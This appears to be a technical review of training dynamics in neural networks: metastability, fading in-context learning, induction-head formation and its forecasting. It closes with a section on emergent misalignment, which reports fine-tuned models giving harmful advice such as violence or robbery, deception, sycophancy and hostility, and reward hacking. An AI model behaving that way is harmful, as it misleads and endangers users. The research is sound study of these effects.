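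SGD would not move the network along this curve, though, because the error is zero everywhere on it, so there is no minibatch noise. Weight decay does not help either, because the sum of the squared weights is 2 everywhere on the curve. Independent noise at temperature $T$ would move the network along the curve at random, taking a time of about $\ell^2/2T$ for a path of length $\ell$. Here $\ell\approx4.4$, so at $T=0.001$ this takes about 10,000 units of time. Halving the temperature only doubles the time. In a large network it is likely to take much longer, because a random walk can also move in many other flat directions.

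A loss barrier on the straight line between two solutions is weak evidence for metastability, and a flat path between them is weak evidence against it. Both measurements give upper bounds on the height of the lowest barrier between the solutions. Testing for hysteresis, or pushing the network slightly towards the other solution to see whether training undoes the change, would give better evidence.

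### In-context learning that fades

The best-documented switch between two working solutions is in in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt to do a task that the model has not stored in its parameters. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to label a handwritten character after seeing eight others with their labels. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. Each class also kept its label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise each class's label.

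One test distinguishes the two solutions by replacing the labels at random with 0 and 1, which makes memorised labels useless. In runs of up to 50 million steps, accuracy on this test rose and later fell, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier experiments with the same set-up stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so they did not see the decline.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues used a smaller version to see what changed inside the model. It had two layers of attention, two labelled characters per prompt and 12,800 classes. Their most useful test swaps the two labels in the prompt. A model that reads the prompt gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the label from training. The balance between these answers shifted between about 3 million and 20 million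 sequences (roughly steps 94,000 to 625,000). This shift was gradual, taking several times as long as all the training before it.

In the final solution, the model picked out the label it had memorised for the character, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Both solutions relied on the same heads in the second layer, which copy a label from the prompt to the output. The heads in the first layer initially attached each character to the label after it, but later attended mainly to their own position.

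Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining layers from different checkpoints of one run. When they took the second layer from the end of training, the network behaved much like the original at every checkpoint after the initial plateau. When they froze the first layer instead, the handover stopped. The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appears at all. When the data required in-context learning, a newly initialised network stayed on a long plateau, but one that started with the second layer from the end of training learned quickly.

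Several settings change the timing, or prevent the switch altogether:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More classes | Higher peak, slower fade |
| More images per class, from 10 to 20 | Higher peak, faster fade |
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider network | Higher peak, slower fade |
| Some classes moderately more common than others | Much later peak, slower fade |
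| Some classes far more common than others | Never appears |
| Penalty on large parameters | Fade slows and then stops, but returns if the penalty is too strong |
| Same image in the prompt and the question | Does not fade |

The last row comes from the 2025 experiments and the rest from those of 2023. The effect of the penalty suggests that in-context learning needs smaller parameters than memorising thousands of classes does. The effect of using identical images suggests that the model otherwise abandons in-context learning because matching two different drawings of one character is less reliable than recalling a fixed label, so memorising eventually gives a slightly lower loss.

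The same handover occurs in other tasks. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. To predict the next symbol, a model can estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence or work out which memorised chain produced it. With 128 chains, predictions for both familiar and new chains improved at about step 600, but those for new chains then worsened. A weighted mixture of four simple algorithms reproduced the model's predictions almost exactly. Such weights can change gradually, although Park and colleagues found some sharp transitions.

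### Loss against complexity

Why would a network first learn a solution that it later abandons? One answer comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. A Bayesian learner does not follow a path through parameter space. It gives every setting a weight according to how well that setting predicts $n$ examples, then adds up the weights in each region. The negative logarithm of a region's total is its free energy, which for large $n$ is approximately

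$$F_n \approx n\,\ell + \lambda \ln n$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss at the best point of the region. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly the region of good parameter settings shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. In an ordinary valley with $d$ parameters, the settings that still fit well after $n$ examples span a width proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ in each direction. Their volume is therefore proportional to $n^{-d/2}$, which gives $\lambda=d/2$. Flat directions make $\lambda$ smaller, so it can serve as a measure of the effective number of parameters.

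Suppose a complex solution has a loss lower by $\Delta\ell$ and a coefficient higher by $\Delta\lambda$. Setting the two free energies equal gives the number of examples at which the preference changes:

$$\frac{n}{\ln n}=\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}$$

With $\Delta\lambda=50$ and a loss gap of $\Delta\ell=0.001$, the simple solution is favoured up to about 670,000 examples. Halving the loss gap raises this to about 1.4 million. The learner thus starts with a simple, less accurate solution and later moves to a complex, more accurate one.

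*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland et al., 2025) tests this idea on a task with two known solutions. Each prompt contains up to 16 noisy points from one of a fixed set of $M$ linear rules, and the model has to predict the next value. The general solution, ridge regression, can fit any linear rule to the points in the prompt, while the specialised solution works out which of the $M$ rules is in use. The specialised solution always has the lower loss, but its advantage shrinks as $M$ grows.

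With few rules, the transformers went straight to the specialised solution. With 16 to 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then left it, and with 362 or more they stayed there. Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ by adding noise to trained networks and measuring how much the loss rose. The specialised solution became more complex as $M$ increased. Its complexity exceeded that of ridge regression from around the value of $M$ where the transformers began to approach ridge regression first, as the account requires. Its estimated complexity levelled off above 32 rules, perhaps because the networks only approximated the ideal solution.

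Another test used a toy model of superposition, a tiny network that compresses several numbers into fewer and then reconstructs them. In the version with six inputs and two hidden values, each input has a direction in a plane, and the network passes through several arrangements of these directions during training. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports that every observed change lowered the loss and raised the complexity. The rise in complexity is the more informative finding, because any training method would be expected to lower the loss. If the smaller terms in the free energy cancel, a Bayesian learner would also make each of these changes at some number of examples. It would make them in the same order as in training if each change reduced the loss less per unit of added complexity than the one before.

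Knowing which solution is preferred is not enough to predict when a network will switch to it. A Bayesian learner compares all regions at once, but a network in training is at one point and has to move between them. In the tilted double well, for example, the preference changes as soon as the tilt passes zero, but the barrier is still almost at its full height, so the switch may come much later. The free energy includes the loss of each solution but not the height of the barrier between them, the learning rate or the batch size. Also, $n$ is the number of examples, not training steps, so if training reuses a fixed data set, $n$ stays the same and the preference never changes, although the network may still switch.

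According to the formula, the more accurate solution should always win in the end, but some ridge networks never specialised. Carroll and colleagues do not settle why. They suggest that the networks may have lacked capacity, training time or the ability to keep learning, or that training may follow a different principle from Bayesian inference.

### Testing the fade for escape

A simple model without noise reproduces the rise and fall of in-context learning. Singh and colleagues' 2025 paper represents the first-layer parts of the two solutions by vectors $a$ and $d$, and the parts they share by $b$ and $c$. If $E_1$ is the squared error of in-context learning and $E_2$ that of its successor, the loss is

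$$L=(E_1+\mu)\,E_2+\alpha\,|a|^2|d|^2$$

The constant $\mu$ is the slight disadvantage of in-context learning, and the last term makes the two solutions compete. The vector $d$ has more entries than $a$, so it takes longer to learn. Suppose in-context learning is complete, so that $E_1=0$, while $d$ is still zero. The competition term has no slope there, because it grows as the square of $d$. The first term still pulls $d$ towards its final value with a strength proportional to $\mu$. The model therefore has no barrier at this point, and the successor begins to grow at once. If $\mu=0$, the pull vanishes and in-context learning persists. This result led Singh and colleagues to try identical images, and the real networks behaved as the model did.

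The evidence from real networks also favours drift, though the experiments were not designed to detect escapes. In the 2023 experiments, the two seeds for each setting showed no qualitative differences. If the switches were escapes, the waits before them would be memoryless. Two memoryless waits differ by more than a factor of two in two thirds of cases, so large mismatches should have been common across so many settings. But two seeds per setting are too few to measure the coefficient of variation.

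Singh and colleagues (2025) ran half of a test for hysteresis. They trained networks on data that permitted only the later solution, then switched them to the standard data. Networks switched early still went through a phase of in-context learning, while those switched late kept the later solution. That solution is therefore stable under the standard settings, at least for the length of the runs. For the other half, a researcher could train networks with identical images until in-context learning is well established, then switch them to the standard data. A barrier would keep some networks in that state for widely varying times, whereas if drift is responsible, all of them should begin to change soon after the switch.

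The largest gap in the evidence is how these switches respond to noise. The main experiments on in-context learning and linear regression varied the data, the size of the network and the penalty on parameters. They did not vary the batch size at a fixed learning rate, or branch many runs from one checkpoint with different data orders. Both tests are practical in a two-layer network. Singh and colleagues' layer swaps would also make it easier to search for a barrier, since the second layer hardly changes and any barrier must lie mostly in the first.

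Two other cases may be better places to look for metastability. The first is the linear-regression networks that stayed with ridge regression. The rules for 128 tasks are also among those for 362, so a researcher could train a network until it specialises on the 128 and then gradually add the rest. If it remained specialised while networks trained from scratch on all 362 stayed with ridge regression, both states would be stable under the same settings. The second is the grammar task, where single runs switched repeatedly between rules. Each such run contains many waits between switches, so a few long runs at several batch sizes could show whether the waits are memoryless and whether they lengthen exponentially as the noise weakens.

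## Attention circuits in language models

The transformers that learned to label handwritten characters used attention heads that copy a label from the prompt. Language models develop a similar mechanism, called the induction circuit, early in pretraining (the long first phase of training, on general text). Researchers know the circuit's parts and can measure each one at every checkpoint, so it is a good case for testing metastability theory outside purpose-built tasks.

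### Two heads that continue a pattern

If the token "atten" is followed by "tion" in a text and "atten" appears again later, an induction circuit raises the probability that "tion" comes next. The circuit needs attention heads in two layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it, so the position of "tion" also carries the information that "atten" came before. In the later layer, a copying head, which most researchers call the induction head, attends to the position whose predecessor matches the current token and copies the token at that position to the output.

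Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the copying (induction) head using a sequence of 50 random tokens followed by an exact copy. They scored each head by the average attention that tokens in the second copy give to the token that came right after their first occurrence. A head that spreads its attention evenly would score about 0.014, and a perfect one 1. During training, the best head's score rose abruptly, as did the model's success at completing the repeats. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, note that in large transformers these heads appear around the same time as a marked change in the loss.

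Neither head can continue a pattern without the other, so the circuit resembles the tasks that give no credit for a partial solution. The resemblance is imperfect because a previous-token head is useful by itself, since two tokens predict the next one better than one does. Simpler solutions can also come first. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, transformers trained on random Markov chains began by giving every symbol equal probability. They then based their predictions on how often each symbol had occurred in the sequence, and later switched rapidly to using which symbols had followed the current one. The simpler solutions seemed to delay the final one. Either a metastable state or a saddle would cause such a delay.

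The circuit's importance can change after it forms. According to *From Copying to Composition* (2026), the direct contribution of the heads that favoured copying in OLMo-2-7B peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion tokens and had fallen below 0.10 nats by 336 billion. Predicting when the circuit will form is therefore not enough to predict how much the finished model will rely on it.

### Random arrival, or a schedule set by the batch

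Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models learned to copy a string at widely varying points in training. They saw similar jumps in performance on three other tasks: completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out who receives a drink if John and Mary go to a shop and John gives it away. As with copying, larger models succeeded earlier on average, and imposing attention patterns from later in training made each ability appear sooner. For copying, the imposed patterns included those of a previous-token head and a copying head, both of which had spread their attention almost evenly one checkpoint earlier.

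This scatter is weak evidence of memoryless waiting. The seeds differed in their initial weights as well as in the noise, and the measured time depended partly on the prompt. Within a single model, prompts for the copying task became solvable at different steps, even though the heads involved overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance. Pythia's checkpoints are also too sparse to show how much the induction circuit's formation time varies, because the next ones after step 512 are at steps 1,000 and 2,000.

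Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models with closer checkpoints and found much more regular timing. In six settings with three seeds each, the seeds agreed closely. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The number of updates before the copying head began to form depended on the batch size $B$ and the context length $C$, the number of tokens in each training sequence:

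$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

At Pythia's settings of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, this gives about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Howe measured the rise slightly later, between 1 and 2 billion tokens.

The two sets of results need not conflict, since a model may have a copying head and still fail a particular prompt. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models for 5,000 steps, and the models learned to complete the repeated word, but none learned the copying task. The induction circuit seems to form at a predictable point in training, while the timing of some abilities that build on it varies widely.

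The exponent of $B$ is also evidence against minibatch noise being what ended the plateau. Doubling the batch halves the effective temperature, so escape over a barrier should take more updates, but in these runs the plateau ended after about 23 per cent fewer. Noise may still have made a small contribution, since larger batches probably also sped up whatever the model had to learn first, which could have hidden it.

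### Runs that end in one of two groups

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* compared the final results of many runs rather than when the ability appeared in each. In one experiment, 200 small transformers of each size were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At intermediate sizes, most runs either largely failed or largely succeeded, and the share of successes grew smoothly with size. A developer who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump in performance even though the probability of success rose gradually.

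The same happened in Qwen2.5, a family of working language models. The researchers made 80 versions of the smallest model, which has 500 million parameters, each time replacing the weights in its last attention layer and its output layer with new random ones. They trained each version on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, nearly all versions scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent the versions split into two groups, and above 20 per cent all of them did about as well as guessing or better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needed a smaller share of questions.

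Escape at a constant rate would produce these groups of successful and failed runs, and doubling the rate would raise a 30 per cent share of successes to 51 per cent. But the groups would look the same if the initial weights determined which runs succeeded. Training the failed runs for longer, without lowering the learning rate, would help distinguish these explanations. If the escape rate is constant, the same fraction of the remaining runs should succeed in another period of the same length.

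### A barrier in the amount of data

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a single attention head should learn to attend to the previous token. The paper calls this a copy head, and it corresponds to the first head of the induction circuit. The theory is Bayesian and finds the most probable attention pattern given the training data and a preference for small weights.

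The barrier comes from softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into shares of attention. If the previous token has a score $s$ and the other $L-1$ tokens have a score of zero, the previous token's share is

$$a = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + L - 1}$$

With 25 tokens, raising the attention $a$ on the previous token from an even share of 0.04 to 0.1 takes a score $s$ of about 1, and raising it to 0.5 takes about 3.2. The penalty on weights grows as $s^2$, so it is about 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. The improvement in fit grows at first roughly as $a^2$, which gives 0.01 and 0.25. A strong preference for the previous token therefore improves the fit much more per unit of penalty than a slight one, which leaves two minima with a barrier between them.

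For sequences of 25 tokens and a vocabulary of 5, the theory predicts that the minimum with focused attention becomes the deeper one at about 300 training sequences. Networks trained with Adam jumped from one pattern to the other at that point. When Lavie and colleagues replaced softmax with a linear function, the pattern developed gradually. They conclude that no signal precedes the softmax transition and that it is intrinsically unpredictable.

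That conclusion is narrower than it seems, because each point on their curve is a separate network trained on a different amount of data. Like other Bayesian accounts, the theory predicts which solution is preferred, not the path a single training run takes. In addition, all the softmax networks they trained with Adam reached the deeper minimum. If the barrier had trapped training, some of the networks trained on slightly more than 300 sequences should have kept even attention.

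### Forecasting the circuit from its first part

Dong predicts when the induction circuit will form from when the previous-token head forms. Each is taken to form at the training step where the best head of its kind passes a score of 0.5. In five Pythia models, the fitted ratio of the induction step to the previous-token step was 1.241. Dong then applied this ratio, unchanged, to six other models. All six predictions were within 25 per cent of the actual step, with a median error of 5 per cent. OLMo-1B, which is from another model family, had a ratio of 1.244.

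The forecast is available only shortly before the circuit forms. If the previous-token head appears at step 800, the circuit is predicted to form 193 steps later, at step 993. That gap is 0.13 per cent of a Pythia run. An error of 5 per cent in the predicted step is about 50 steps, a quarter of the warning time. A version that needs less compute uses one attention score at step 512, so it can give earlier notice, with a median error of 12.8 per cent.

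The test was also easier than it sounds. Five of the six test models were variants of Pythia trained on the same data with duplicates removed. All Pythia models use the same batch size and context length, so Aoyama and colleagues' formula implies that they should form the circuit at about the same step. Predicting the average step from the first five models each time might have worked nearly as well. Dong did show that 200 randomly chosen heads gave much worse forecasts, with an error of 42.5 per cent, but that constant forecast would be harder to beat.

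The steps are estimates because Dong interpolated between checkpoints, and Pythia's early checkpoints are about a factor of 2 apart, much more than the ratio of 1.241. With other thresholds and interpolation methods, the median error ranged from 4.4 to 13 per cent, so the close match for OLMo-1B is probably partly luck. Aoyama and colleagues left out OLMo models because the earliest checkpoints they knew of, at 4 billion tokens, probably came after the switch.

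Dong's forecast barely conflicts with the work of Lavie and colleagues or Baherwani and colleagues, though Dong presents it as a counterexample to both. The theory of Lavie and colleagues concerns the arrival of the previous-token head, which Dong's method has to observe before it can forecast anything. Baherwani and colleagues found that abilities appear at scattered times, but some of those abilities need more than the induction circuit, and the forecasts Dong made in advance cover only induction.

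### Whether the forecast supports escape theory

Dong derives the ratio from escape theory. If every part that must fall into place multiplies the mean wait by $e^{\beta}$, a circuit with $K$ parts and its one-part precursor should satisfy

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[t_{\text{circuit}}]}{\mathbb{E}[t_{\text{precursor}}]} = e^{\beta (K-1)}$$

provided that both have equally many places to form and make attempts equally often. This is a ratio of averages, whereas the forecasts were for single runs. Memoryless waits scatter so widely that the ratio in a single run could be almost anything. If the two waits were independent and memoryless, the median forecast error would be 83 per cent, and all six forecasts would fall within 25 per cent about four times in a million.

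A more generous version starts the second wait when the previous-token head appears, and assumes that the remaining wait is memoryless, with a mean of 24.1 per cent of the time already elapsed. The median error would then be about 13 per cent, and the chance of six models having a median error of 5 per cent or less would be under one in ten. The measured accuracy is only weak evidence against this version, because four fifths of the predicted time has already passed when the forecast begins. But if the first wait were due to chance, there would be no reason for the second to be proportional to it.

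Dong's answer is that both stages share a pace, which varies between runs and cancels in the ratio. In networks that learned circuits of increasing depth, the durations of successive stages had a correlation of 0.89. This would explain the proportionality, but it conflicts with memoryless waiting. Let each duration be the run's pace multiplied by an independent memoryless wait. If the pace has mean 1 and variance $v$, the covariance of two durations is $v$ and the variance of each is $1 + 2v$, so their correlation is

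$$\frac{v}{1+2v}$$

This is always below 0.5, however much the pace varies. A correlation of 0.89 means little randomness is left once the pace is known, though the figure is rough because the experiment had only six seeds. Assuming a shared pace therefore saves the forecast, but it means giving up the memoryless waits that Dong's derivation depends on.

The fitted value of $\beta$ leads to the same conclusion. The ratio of 1.241 gives $\beta = 0.22$, which Dong adjusts to 0.23 after a comparison with a second circuit. At that value each additional part lengthens the wait by only 26 per cent, whereas in Dong's controlled parity task one more part lengthened it at least elevenfold. If 0.23 were the exponent in Kramers' law, the barrier would be about a quarter as high as the temperature, which is too low for the law to hold. Dong accepts that real circuits do not form by blind search and suggests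 that most of their parts receive credit individually. The ratio may still be a useful empirical constant, but any process in which the first head helps the second to grow at the model's own pace could produce such a constant.

Dong offers further, though weak, evidence that the parts have to work together. Across seven abilities and three sizes of Pythia, switching off one part left a median of 17 per cent of the ability, while switching off a random other head left all of it. But Dong counted a head as a part only if the ability depended on it, so the result follows largely from the definition. The test was also done on the finished circuit, and a circuit whose parts had formed one at a time would fail just as completely when one was switched off.

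### A threshold in the data mix

The training data affected the induction circuit's arrival much more than any noise setting did. Dong trained a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on ordinary text mixed with passages of repeated tokens, which reward induction. The circuit formed in none of 12 runs when these passages made up 26 per cent or less of the mix, but in four of five runs at 28 per cent. Larger batches did not help at 20 per cent, where the circuit never formed even with eight times as many tokens per step. In a 410-million-parameter model, the threshold was lower, at about 17 per cent.

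Aoyama and colleagues found a comparable boundary with artificial text built from the word-pair statistics of real text. They varied how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it again, and found that the second mattered more. When a tenth of the positions held a recurring token, copying heads formed if the same token followed it at least 30 per cent of the time, but not at 10 or 20 per cent.

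The 26 per cent figure cannot apply to pretraining in general, because Pythia models learn induction from ordinary text within about a thousand steps, with no added passages. Dong's largest batch in this experiment had 64 sequences, compared with 1,024 in pretraining, and Dong warns that the constants are specific to the experimental set-up. In Dong's controlled tasks, a threshold appeared only when the model always had more to learn from the rest of the data. The threshold in these tasks seems to depend on the circuit's share of the gradient, and therefore on its competition with other learning.

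Dong explains the threshold as a fold. Let $\phi$ measure how complete the circuit is, from 0 to 1, and let $c$ be the share of useful data. Other learning erodes a partial circuit in proportion to $\phi$, while the useful data build it at a rate that vanishes faster than $\phi$ near zero:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = c\,G(\phi) - r\phi$$

Here $r$ is the rate of erosion. For small $c$ the circuit always decays. Above a critical value of $c$, a stable completed state appears, along with an unstable state that acts as the top of a barrier. The empty state, $\phi = 0$, also remains stable, so a network that starts there still needs noise to form the circuit.

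The measured delays suggest that the empty state disappears in a fold, rather than surviving behind a barrier. Near the threshold $c_0$, the delays grew as $(c - c_0)^{-0.62}$. A noise-free system slows down in a similar way, with an exponent of $-0.5$, just after its resting state vanishes in a fold. However, the measured exponent is sensitive to the value chosen for $c_0$.

### When the circuit can no longer form

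The order of the data mattered as well. Dong trained copies of the 70-million-parameter model on plain text for different lengths of time before adding the repeated passages, then measured how long the circuit took to appear:

| Steps on plain text first | Steps until the circuit formed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 506 ± 44 |
| 600 | 1,108 ± 66 |
| 1,200 | 1,115 ± 65 |
| 3,600 | Not formed after 4,400 |

Each mean comes from five seeds, and the coefficient of variation is at most about 0.2 whether the margins are standard deviations or standard errors. Five memoryless waiting times would almost never vary so little. In this experiment the circuit formed after a fairly regular delay once the data changed, which again favours drift.

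The damage was not visible in the validation loss, which fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63 nats during the training on plain text. The final value is remarkably low for such a small model, so the text was probably narrow or repetitive, and ordinary pretraining may do less harm. Larger models kept the ability to learn the circuit for longer. The limit was about 3,200 steps at 70 million parameters and more than 8,000 at 410 million.

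What changed was where the heads attended. Their attention became more concentrated as the plain-text training went on, in close step with the growing delay (a correlation of 0.93). An identity in Dong's paper shows how this could slow learning. If a head gives a share $a_j$ of its attention to position $j$, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the score $s_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(\ell_j - \bar\ell)$$

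where $\ell_j$ is how fast the loss would rise with more attention to position $j$, and $\bar\ell$ is the average of these rates, weighted by attention. A useful position that receives a hundredth of its former attention therefore gets about a hundredth of its former push. Learning can then become extremely slow even if there is no barrier.

Dong tested this by giving parts of the damaged models new random weights. In an attention head, the query and key weights determine where it attends, and the value and output weights determine what it passes on. All six models formed the circuit with new query and key weights, but none did with new value and output weights or with no reset. Replacing all the attention weights also worked in all six, so resetting the query and key weights accounts for the whole repair.

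Even a model that had lost the ability formed the circuit when repeated passages made up more than about 71 per cent of the data. The extra repetition could have removed a barrier or strengthened a weak gradient. The test proposed for the parity task, shifting one head's attention partway towards the right position, could distinguish these explanations in a damaged model.

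## Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a small set of examples, usually to adapt it to one kind of task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

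In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) obtained the same effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) includes the example of a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model's list began with robbing a bank. Broad misalignment can also follow reward hacking, but the experiments in this section mostly use plain fine-tuning on bad answers.

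### Counting misaligned answers

Most studies ask the fine-tuned model a few open-ended questions many times each, then have a second model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and the misalignment rate is the share of such answers.

This rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20 per cent on their eight main questions, which they picked because the answers were interesting, but 6 per cent on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A rate of a few per cent is also hard to interpret without a control model trained on harmless data. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 5.9 and 4.5 per cent after fine-tuning on harmless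 aesthetic and scatological preferences, slightly more than the 4.0 per cent that other researchers had found after training on deliberately misaligned code.

The cut-off at 30 can also make a steady change look sudden. Suppose the judge's alignment scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, and their mean falls from 75 to 60, 45 and 30 at equal intervals of training. The share of answers below 30 then rises from 0.1 to 2, 16 and 50 per cent. The mean score is a better measure for detecting a sudden change.

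A single misalignment rate also does not show which behaviours changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen data sets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hostility to humans. They used 3,202 test items, left out those from the same domain as the training data, and compared each model with itself before fine-tuning. For twelve of the data sets, they also trained control models on harmless answers to the same prompts, and these models hardly changed. Some models with nearly the same rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions had very different profiles across the eight behaviours.

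The overall rate is thus a poor order parameter. It could rise smoothly while individual behaviours switch one after another, just as the total loss can fall smoothly while a network learns separate skills in jumps. Domingues and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, so their profiles do not show when each behaviour changed. Scoring the eight behaviours at frequent checkpoints would show this.

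### A rank-1 adapter that turns

Many of these experiments use low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the corrected matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ a single row $a$. The adapter then computes one number, $a\cdot x$, from its input $x$ and adds that multiple of $b$ to the output. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

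*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single rank-1 adapter on one weight matrix is enough to cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues reached a misalignment rate of 40 per cent in a 14-billion-parameter model, with 99 per cent of its answers coherent. The adapter's direction turned within a narrow window of training steps. When Turner and colleagues scaled up the adapter's effect, the matching change in behaviour appeared over the same window. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) notes that Turner and colleagues saw the transition across model families and sizes.

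Scaling an adapter changes its strength but not its direction. The experiment therefore indicates that the direction changed abruptly. The strength, and with it the behaviour of the unscaled model, could still have changed gradually. The abrupt change in direction meets the rule for a genuine switch, because a measure of the network's internals changed quickly, but it does not show that the adapter escaped over a barrier.

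A noise-free calculation produces a similar turn. A rank-1 adapter is itself a linear network with two layers and a hidden width of one, and training normally starts with $b$ at zero and $a$ random. Let $M$ be the direction in which the loss falls fastest as $W$ changes, written as a matrix that includes the factor $\alpha$. While the adapter is small, $M$ stays roughly constant and gradient descent gives

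$$\dot b = M a, \qquad \dot a = M^{\top} b$$

The part of $a$ that lies along $M$'s strongest input direction grows as $\cosh(\sigma t)$, where $\sigma$ is the largest singular value of $M$. A random vector with $d$ entries has only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length along that direction, so the growing part does not dominate until

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\ln(2\sqrt d)$$

With $d = 5{,}000$ this is about $5/\sigma$. The growing part's share of the squared length of $a$ then rises from 10 to 90 per cent within about $2.2/\sigma$. The calculation ignores the weaker directions of $M$, and Adam would change the timing. But the calculation shows that an adapter's direction can stay nearly constant for a while and then change, without any barrier or noise. Varying the batch size would show whether noise contributes.

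### Behaviour that changes after the gradient peak

In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) studied the outputs of models during fine-tuning. They defined order parameters in plain English, such as how aligned or wordy an answer is, and had a language model score the outputs on them. They also measured how much the distribution of outputs changes during training, then calculated how much of the total change each order parameter captures.

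This measure reflects how well an observer could tell, from one answer, whether the model produced it before or after a given step. Suppose no answers were misaligned before the step and 20 per cent were afterwards. An observer who knows only whether an answer is misaligned would guess correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If every answer after the step were also shorter than every answer before it, length alone would let the observer guess correctly every time. A large change in outputs can therefore include only a small change in alignment.

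Their main result on timing is that the behaviour changed after the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) peaked. Truong describes the delay as substantial and the peak as an early warning.

Steady, noise-free learning also produces a delay. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the gradient on each layer's weight for a feature of strength $s$ is proportional to $\sqrt{u}\,(s-u)$, where $u$ is how much of the feature the network has learned, and is largest at $u = s/3$. In the earlier example with $s = 0.8$ and a starting response of $10^{-6}$, the gradient peaks after about 8.1 units of time, but the network reaches nine tenths of full strength after about 9.9. A behaviour that needs most of the feature therefore appears well after the peak. Drift to a threshold would produce the order that Arnold and Lörch observed, although that order doesn't rule out an escape.

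### Cycles of misalignment and realignment

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how robust these results are by alternately making a model misaligned and aligned again. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 personal finance questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs used risky, safe and then risky answers, while others used safe, risky and then safe ones, with about 700 steps per phase. They tried a rank-1 adapter and also rank-32 adapters on all the target modules. At regular intervals they asked the model the usual eight questions 50 times each.

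Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on risky advice, which made it misaligned, as in earlier work. When they switched to safe advice, the misalignment rate fell sharply within five steps, or 40 examples. The model then stayed aligned even when they switched back to risky advice.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, renewed training on risky advice made the model misaligned again. According to their abstract, the rapid realignment also largely disappeared. Training on bad medical advice gave similar trends. The apparent lasting effect of the model's history was therefore mostly an effect of answer length.

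Rao and colleagues also looked for the turn that Turner and colleagues had reported. If $v_t$ is an adapter's weight vector at step $t$, they calculated

$$c_t = \cos\!\big(v_{t+5}-v_t,\; v_{t-5}-v_t\big)$$

which is $-1$ if the vector moves in a straight line and $+1$ if it turns back on itself. In the first risky phase $c_t$ had a sharp peak near step 200, but the later phases had many peaks and troughs whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm had one spike, also near step 200, which they consider spurious. They conclude that neither measure consistently tracks misalignment.

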